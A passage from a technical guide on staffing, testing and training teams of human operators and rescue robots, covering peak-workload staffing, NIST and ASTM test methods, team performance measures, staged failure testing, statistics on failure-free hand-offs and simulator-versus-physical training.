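| Search courses in Brisbane | 3 or 4 | 1 | One safety observer per robot |
| Quarry in Switzerland | 4 | 1 | Scientists at a second station, and safety staff |
| Laboratory benches | 12 | 1 | A floor operator who watched and reset the robots |

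A team that wants to copy a published ratio of people to robots should ask who else was on site, what happened when two robots needed help at the same time, and how long the robots could safely wait.

### Staffing for the busiest moment

*Teams* suggests asking how many people it takes to manage a given number of robots efficiently, with changes of autonomy and hand-offs between people, instead of the usual question of how many robots one person can manage. The answer depends on the busiest moment of the mission, because operators cannot save idle time for when robots need help later.

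The team can work through the following steps before it sets out:

1. List everything people have to do in each part of the mission, including checking finds, talking on the radio and watching over the crew.
2. Estimate how long each job takes and how long it can wait. Use slow times, including the time needed to regain awareness.
3. Find the worst combination of jobs that could reasonably happen at once. Include a failure that affects several robots.
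4. Assign people to these jobs until each one starts in time.
5. Look for ways to make the peak smaller, such as postponing a task or parking a robot.
6. Give one person two roles only if the roles do not get busy together.
7. Add people for relief, and decide which robots to stop if somebody becomes unavailable.

In an invented example, one robot has to open a valve in a damaged plant while two others search for survivors. In an hour, people spend 12 minutes on the valve, 10 helping the search robots, 10 checking pictures and 8 on the radio. This adds up to 40 minutes, or 67% of one person's time, so one operator seems to be enough.

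The busiest moment comes when four things happen at once.

| Job | Takes | Can wait |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the valve by teleoperation | 4 min | Not once it has started |
| Help a search robot that is slipping on a ramp | 2 min | 30 s |
| Answer the incident commander on the radio | 1 min | 1 min |
| Check a picture that may show a survivor | 30 s | 2 min |

The person at the valve can do nothing else for four minutes. A second person can help the robot on the ramp and then check the picture just in time, but would be a minute and a half late for the radio call. Answering the radio first would leave the robot slipping for too long. The team therefore needs three people for these jobs and a fourth to watch over the crew.

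The team can reduce this to three people by keeping the search robots off ramps while the valve is turning. The second person can then answer the radio and check the picture in time. Alternatively, the crew's lookout could take the radio calls, if answering them doesn't require looking at a screen. The search could then continue on the ramps, but the lookout would be less attentive to the crew during calls.

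Under Murphy and Burke's rule, three robots with one payload each would need seven people. A crew of three is defensible only if the robots can drive themselves and filter out most false alarms. If the robots start to need constant help, the team should stop one of the search robots or call in more people. Both are much easier before the valve starts to turn.

A team that works in shifts also needs more people than positions. If the operation lasts twelve hours and each person works for four, three positions require nine people. Cutting one position would save three people, which helps when experts are scarce. But if the cut leaves nobody to help the robot on the ramp, the team should plan to park that robot first.

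The team can use the same list to decide what to do if one of the two operators falls ill. The remaining operator can park both search robots, have the person watching over the crew take the radio, and then turn the valve. The search takes longer, but no robot needs help while the only operator is busy.

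## Testing and training the team

A staffing plan depends on estimates of how quickly people notice a problem, understand it and act. A team can check those estimates only by testing the people and robots together. In *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) observe that testing has instead focused on the machine's performance and reliability and left out how well it works with its operators.

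### Why separate tests mislead

The American standards institute NIST puts a common view of the problem into an equation in *Introduction to Ground Robot Test Methods* (2022):

mission success = robotic system capabilities + remote operator proficiency

A good robot needs a good operator, but combining their separate test results leaves out how well they work together. Suppose a robot frees itself from 80% of the places where it gets stuck. In a separate test, an operator watching one stuck robot frees it 90% of the time. Together they should recover in 80% + 20% × 90% = 98% of cases. On a real mission, however, the operator is also checking pictures and notices only half the times the robot needs help. The recovery rate falls to 80% + 20% × 50% × 90% = 89%, so the team fails more than five times as often as predicted from the separate tests.

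Morey and Rayo's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* describes a method that tests people and machines together while the task gets harder. Morey and Rayo use the trend in performance to anticipate how the team will cope with situations nobody has tested. For example, two teams might both regain control of a robot in about 20 seconds when the link has a one-second delay. With a three-second delay, one team might need 30 seconds and the other two minutes. A test with only the one-second delay would miss this difference. Morey and Rayo's group has used the method in healthcare and intelligence analysis, so its value for rescue robots is still a guess, though a reasonable one.

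### What the standard tests measure

The best-developed tests for rescue robots come from NIST and the standards body ASTM International. NIST's *Ground Robot Tests* describes a collection of more than 50 methods for ground, aerial and maritime robots. Each specifies an apparatus, a procedure, a metric and what counts as a fault. In the stair test, for example, a robot climbs a staircase of a set width and angle up to 30 times. The operator sits out of sight and earshot, so they have to rely on the interface.

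Under NIST's *Guide for Evaluating, Purchasing, and Training with Response Robots*, from about 2013, a robot passes if it has no failures in 10 repetitions, at most one in 20, or at most three in 30. The rule is meant to show 80% reliability with 80% confidence. A robot that fails a fifth of the time would have about a 20% chance of passing.

The guide also lets developers repeat a test until they are satisfied and withhold the results of unsuccessful trials. Any further trial must include 30 repetitions, but the same robot would still have about a 38% chance of passing at least once in three trials. Buyers should therefore ask how many trials a robot needed to pass.

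The tests also measure operators. An operator's score is their rate of work as a percentage of the rate achieved by an expert the developer chooses. If the expert completes 20 tasks in ten minutes and a trainee completes 12, the trainee scores 60%. NIST suggests calling scores below 40% novice, 40–79% proficient and 80% or more expert. For robots with some autonomy, the older guide also records the share of time the operator spends interacting with the robot, as a rough measure of workload.

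These methods are good for comparing robots and practising basic skills, but they are not designed to test how a team handles the unexpected. NIST says that the tests should not surprise anybody and that operators should practise them. The tests therefore cannot show whether an operator would notice an unannounced failure.

Hand-offs also seem to be missing from published standards for response robots. ASTM's *Subcommittee E54.09 on Response Robots* listed 24 published standards in May 2026, on subjects such as terrain, radio range, searching and endurance. Three titles mention operator proficiency, and none mentions hand-offs or team performance. The same month, The Robot Report's *NIST proposes a baseline performance benchmark for humanoid robots* (2026) described another proposal for testing what robots can do.

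Research on human–machine teams has no agreed set of tests, so for now a rescue team has to choose its own measures. Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues (2025) say in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* that the field lacks requirements for effective research and has many methods that nobody has brought together.

### Seven measures of a team

The following set covers the main ways in which coordination can fail.

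| Measure | Definition | How to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Mission result | Share of tasks completed correctly, with damage and false reports listed separately | An observer who knows the true layout checks the results |
| Time to regain effective control | Time from the start of a problem to the first command that brings lasting progress | Robot log and video |
| Helpful requests | Share of help requests that lead to an intervention and then to progress | Robot log |
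| Missed interventions | Share of situations needing help in which nobody stepped in while the robot could still hold safely | A reviewer judges the recordings |
| Mode errors | Commands per hour that show a mistaken belief about who has control or what the controls move | Video of the operator's hands and screen |
| Workload | The operator's rating on a standard questionnaire, and the share of time spent on the robot | Questionnaire after each run, and the interface log |
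| Agreement on the task | Share of questions about the task on which the operator's answer matches the robot's records | Pause the test, hide the screen and ask |

The time to regain control is measured from when the problem begins, because some failures produce no alert. Ending the measurement at the operator's first command would reward people who use the joystick before they know what is wrong.

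A team should read some of these measures together. Suppose two robots each need help ten times. One sends four requests, which all lead to progress, but nobody notices the other six problems. The other sends 15 requests, nine of which lead to progress, and only one problem goes unnoticed. The first robot has a perfect score for helpful requests, but the second is much safer.

Even when the operator and the robot agree, both may have the wrong room marked as searched, so the tester should compare both with the true state of the building. The questions should cover what will happen next as well as where the robot is.

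A team could also count how often its members share useful information before anyone asks for it. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) reviews research on human teams and reports that those whose members do this generally perform better. This finding may not hold for robots, because their extra messages can easily overload an operator.

### A test in five stages

The measures are useful only if the test is hard enough to reveal problems. If the team adds one difficulty at a time, it can more easily tell what caused a bad result.

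| Stage | What the testers do | What should stop deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runs | Run the mission with everything working | A dangerous movement, a false report that an area is clear, or a success rate below the agreed minimum |
| Planted failures | Block a track, shift the robot's position on its map by one door, or switch off an alert | The operator misses a failure that could hurt someone or end the mission, or regains control after the safe holding time |
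| Degraded link | Add delay, reduce bandwidth, then cut the link without warning | The robot breaks its agreed rule for lost contact or carries out an expired command |
| Second simultaneous failure | Stop another robot while the operator is helping the first | Either robot passes its safe holding time, or a command goes to the wrong robot |
| Change of operator | Bring in a new operator partway through a task | The newcomer cannot give the robot's position, mode and next action, or two sets of controls work at once |

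The team should set the limits before it sees results, because it is tempting to excuse a failure after weeks of preparation. It can tell the operators that failures may occur, but not which ones or when. Some runs should have no planted failure, or the operators will learn to look for one every time.

The testers also need a way to stop a run safely. For valve tasks, they can use a dummy valve with no pressure behind it. The safety observer should still be able to see any information that a planted failure hides from the operator.

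A team that changes the robot to fix a problem should then return to the ordinary runs. NIST similarly calls for repeating the whole set of tests whenever a robot's configuration changes, because improving one ability can harm another. For example, adding an arm may make a robot worse at climbing stairs.

### How many clean hand-offs are enough?

Suppose a team completes 30 hand-offs without a failure. If the true failure rate is *p* and the hand-offs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰. The highest failure rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence makes that chance equal to 5%:

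(1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

The true failure rate could therefore still be about one in ten. At that rate, a mission with ten hand-offs would have a 63% chance of at least one failure.

The upper limit is approximately 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials without a failure. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends this rule to surgeons, who may otherwise assume that an operation is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet.

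| Hand-offs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

At five minutes each, 300 hand-offs take 25 hours. If one of them fails, the team needs about 470 in total to reach the same 1% limit. It cannot leave the failure out of the count. If it changes the system to fix the fault, it should restart the count, because the earlier hand-offs tested a different system.

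The calculation also assumes that hand-offs are independent and equally likely to fail, which is not true of repeated runs on one course. The operator learns where the robot gets stuck, and a fault that appears only near glass doors will never appear on a course without them. In the extreme case where the course alone determined the result, 30 clean runs would provide no more evidence than one.

A rough correction is

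effective number of runs = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

where *m* is the number of runs on each course and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ρ = 0.5, 30 runs on one course are worth about two independent runs, and the upper limit rises to 79%. Three runs on each of ten courses are worth 15, with a limit of 18%. The team rarely knows ρ, but it can still see that new courses, operators and faults are worth more than extra repetitions.

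### Virtual and physical teams compared

A simulator can provide hundreds of hand-offs cheaply, but people may behave differently in it. Dallas, Getachew and colleagues tested this with 28 people in *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026). Half walked around two university buildings, and the other half moved through a copy of them on a computer screen.

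Each participant protected two computer servers with the help of two patrolling robots, which sent video and alerts. People playing hackers tried to take over the servers, and a participant could interrupt a hacker by coming within a metre. The servers heated up and needed regular venting. Participants could vent a server from a monitoring room until it passed 80°C, after which they had to go to it. Each participant completed three 15-minute trials, and each trial was paused four times for questions about the situation.

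In the final trial, the average scores for protecting the servers were 0.88 in the buildings and 0.91 on screen, not a significant difference (p = 0.337). Trust, situation awareness and the sense of being present didn't differ significantly either. Workload was higher in the buildings, at about 70 out of 100 compared with 58 (p = 0.046), but the difference was not significant across all three trials (p = 0.168). The type of effort differed more clearly, with the task more physically demanding in the buildings and more mentally demanding on screen.

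People also described different strategies. Those in the buildings mostly stayed in the monitoring room and went out when necessary, while those working on screen more often patrolled and tried to predict where the next hacker would appear. People on screen tended to describe the virtual robots as assistants, while people in the buildings compared the physical ones to security cameras or pagers. Several people on screen complained about how slowly they walked, although the researchers had set the speed to match their own.

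Dallas and colleagues conclude that simulations are a high-fidelity substitute when estimating performance and general human factors. This conclusion seems too strong. With 14 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only large differences, of about one standard deviation or more. The researchers who analysed the interviews also knew which group each person was in, which could have influenced the themes they found.

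For training, the difference in strategy matters more than the similar scores. A firefighter who learns on screen to patrol between robots may plan routes that are too tiring in protective clothing. Remote operators use a screen in either case, so their habits may transfer better, but the study didn't test this. Its participants did not drive the robots, and nobody trained in one setting and then worked in the other.

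Simulators still have an advantage for training on rare and dangerous failures. Dallas and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people trained in virtual reality to operate construction robots developed better situation awareness than those trained physically, which they attribute to practice with robot failures too dangerous to stage. A team could therefore practise procedures and rare faults in a simulator, then check on a physical course that people use the same strategies and get similar scores as in the simulator.

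### Training people and robots together

The older NIST guide suggests that new operators start with one skill at a time. They first learn to move the camera, then to follow a path and avoid obstacles, and later to drive and use the camera together. A set of ten 10-minute tests scores the whole range of skills. NIST calls robot operation a very perishable skill and recommends regular practice, so a certificate from last year is weak evidence of how well someone can drive today.

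Short tests can miss fatigue. *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* (2022), a report on a field exercise, identifies the demands on the operator's attention as the main limit on performance. Operators had to drive while working out what was around the robot, and doing both contributed greatly to how soon they showed signs of high workload and fatigue. At least some exercises should therefore last as long as a real shift.

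Much less seems to be known about training people and robots as a unit. In Kim and colleagues' rescue game, a stored routine seemed to hurt players once the task changed, so a team should vary its exercises before it relies on a routine. Novices also tend to step in earlier than experienced operators, so some exercises should include problems that the robot will solve if people leave it alone.

Software updates can make part of this training out of date. If an update makes a robot reverse out of narrow gaps instead of stopping, an operator trained to take over at that point may interrupt a good recovery. The operator needs to see the new behaviour and how it fails during training, before the next mission.

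### Rehearsing on a replica

A replica lets the team practise the job it is about to do, as the operators at the German chemical plant did on a substitute valve. NIST describes a similar approach for car bombs, in which a robot must show the necessary skills on copies of the test equipment before it tries similar tasks on a real vehicle.

The replica should match whatever could change the operator's decisions. For a valve, this includes its height, the space around it, the stiffness of the lever, the lighting and the link delay. The replica does not otherwise need to look like the original. If nobody knows how stiff the lever is, the team should rehearse with a loose one, a stiff one and one that jams.

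Operators can stand beside the robot at first to see how its movements relate to the picture on the screen. They should then repeat the job from the control post, using only the interface. A final rehearsal should include the whole crew, a deliberately introduced failure and a decision to abandon the attempt, because backing the robot away from a half-turned valve may need as much practice as opening the valve.

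### Reviewing the mission

People's memories of a mission are unreliable. NIST records each test with four synchronised videos, which show the robot from at least two angles, the operator's screen and the operator's actions. According to NIST, the impressions novices form from the interface are typically wrong, so reviewing their mistakes on video helps them. The test administrator and the operator also discuss each trial as soon as it ends.

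After a mission, each person should write a short account before watching the recordings, so that the others' versions do not influence it. The team can then compare the accounts with the robot's log. For every surprise, the team should find out when somebody could first have noticed that the operator's beliefs differed from the robot's records. If the difference was visible on the screen but nobody saw it, the display or the division of work may need to change. More operator training will not provide the missing signal if the robot had no record of the problem.

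The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites an argument that the search for unexpected interactions should be continuous, from development into operation. A team can do this by deliberately recreating the failure behind each near miss in its next test. It should also log successful hand-offs, because three failures in 30 hand-offs should lead to very different decisions from three in 3,000.
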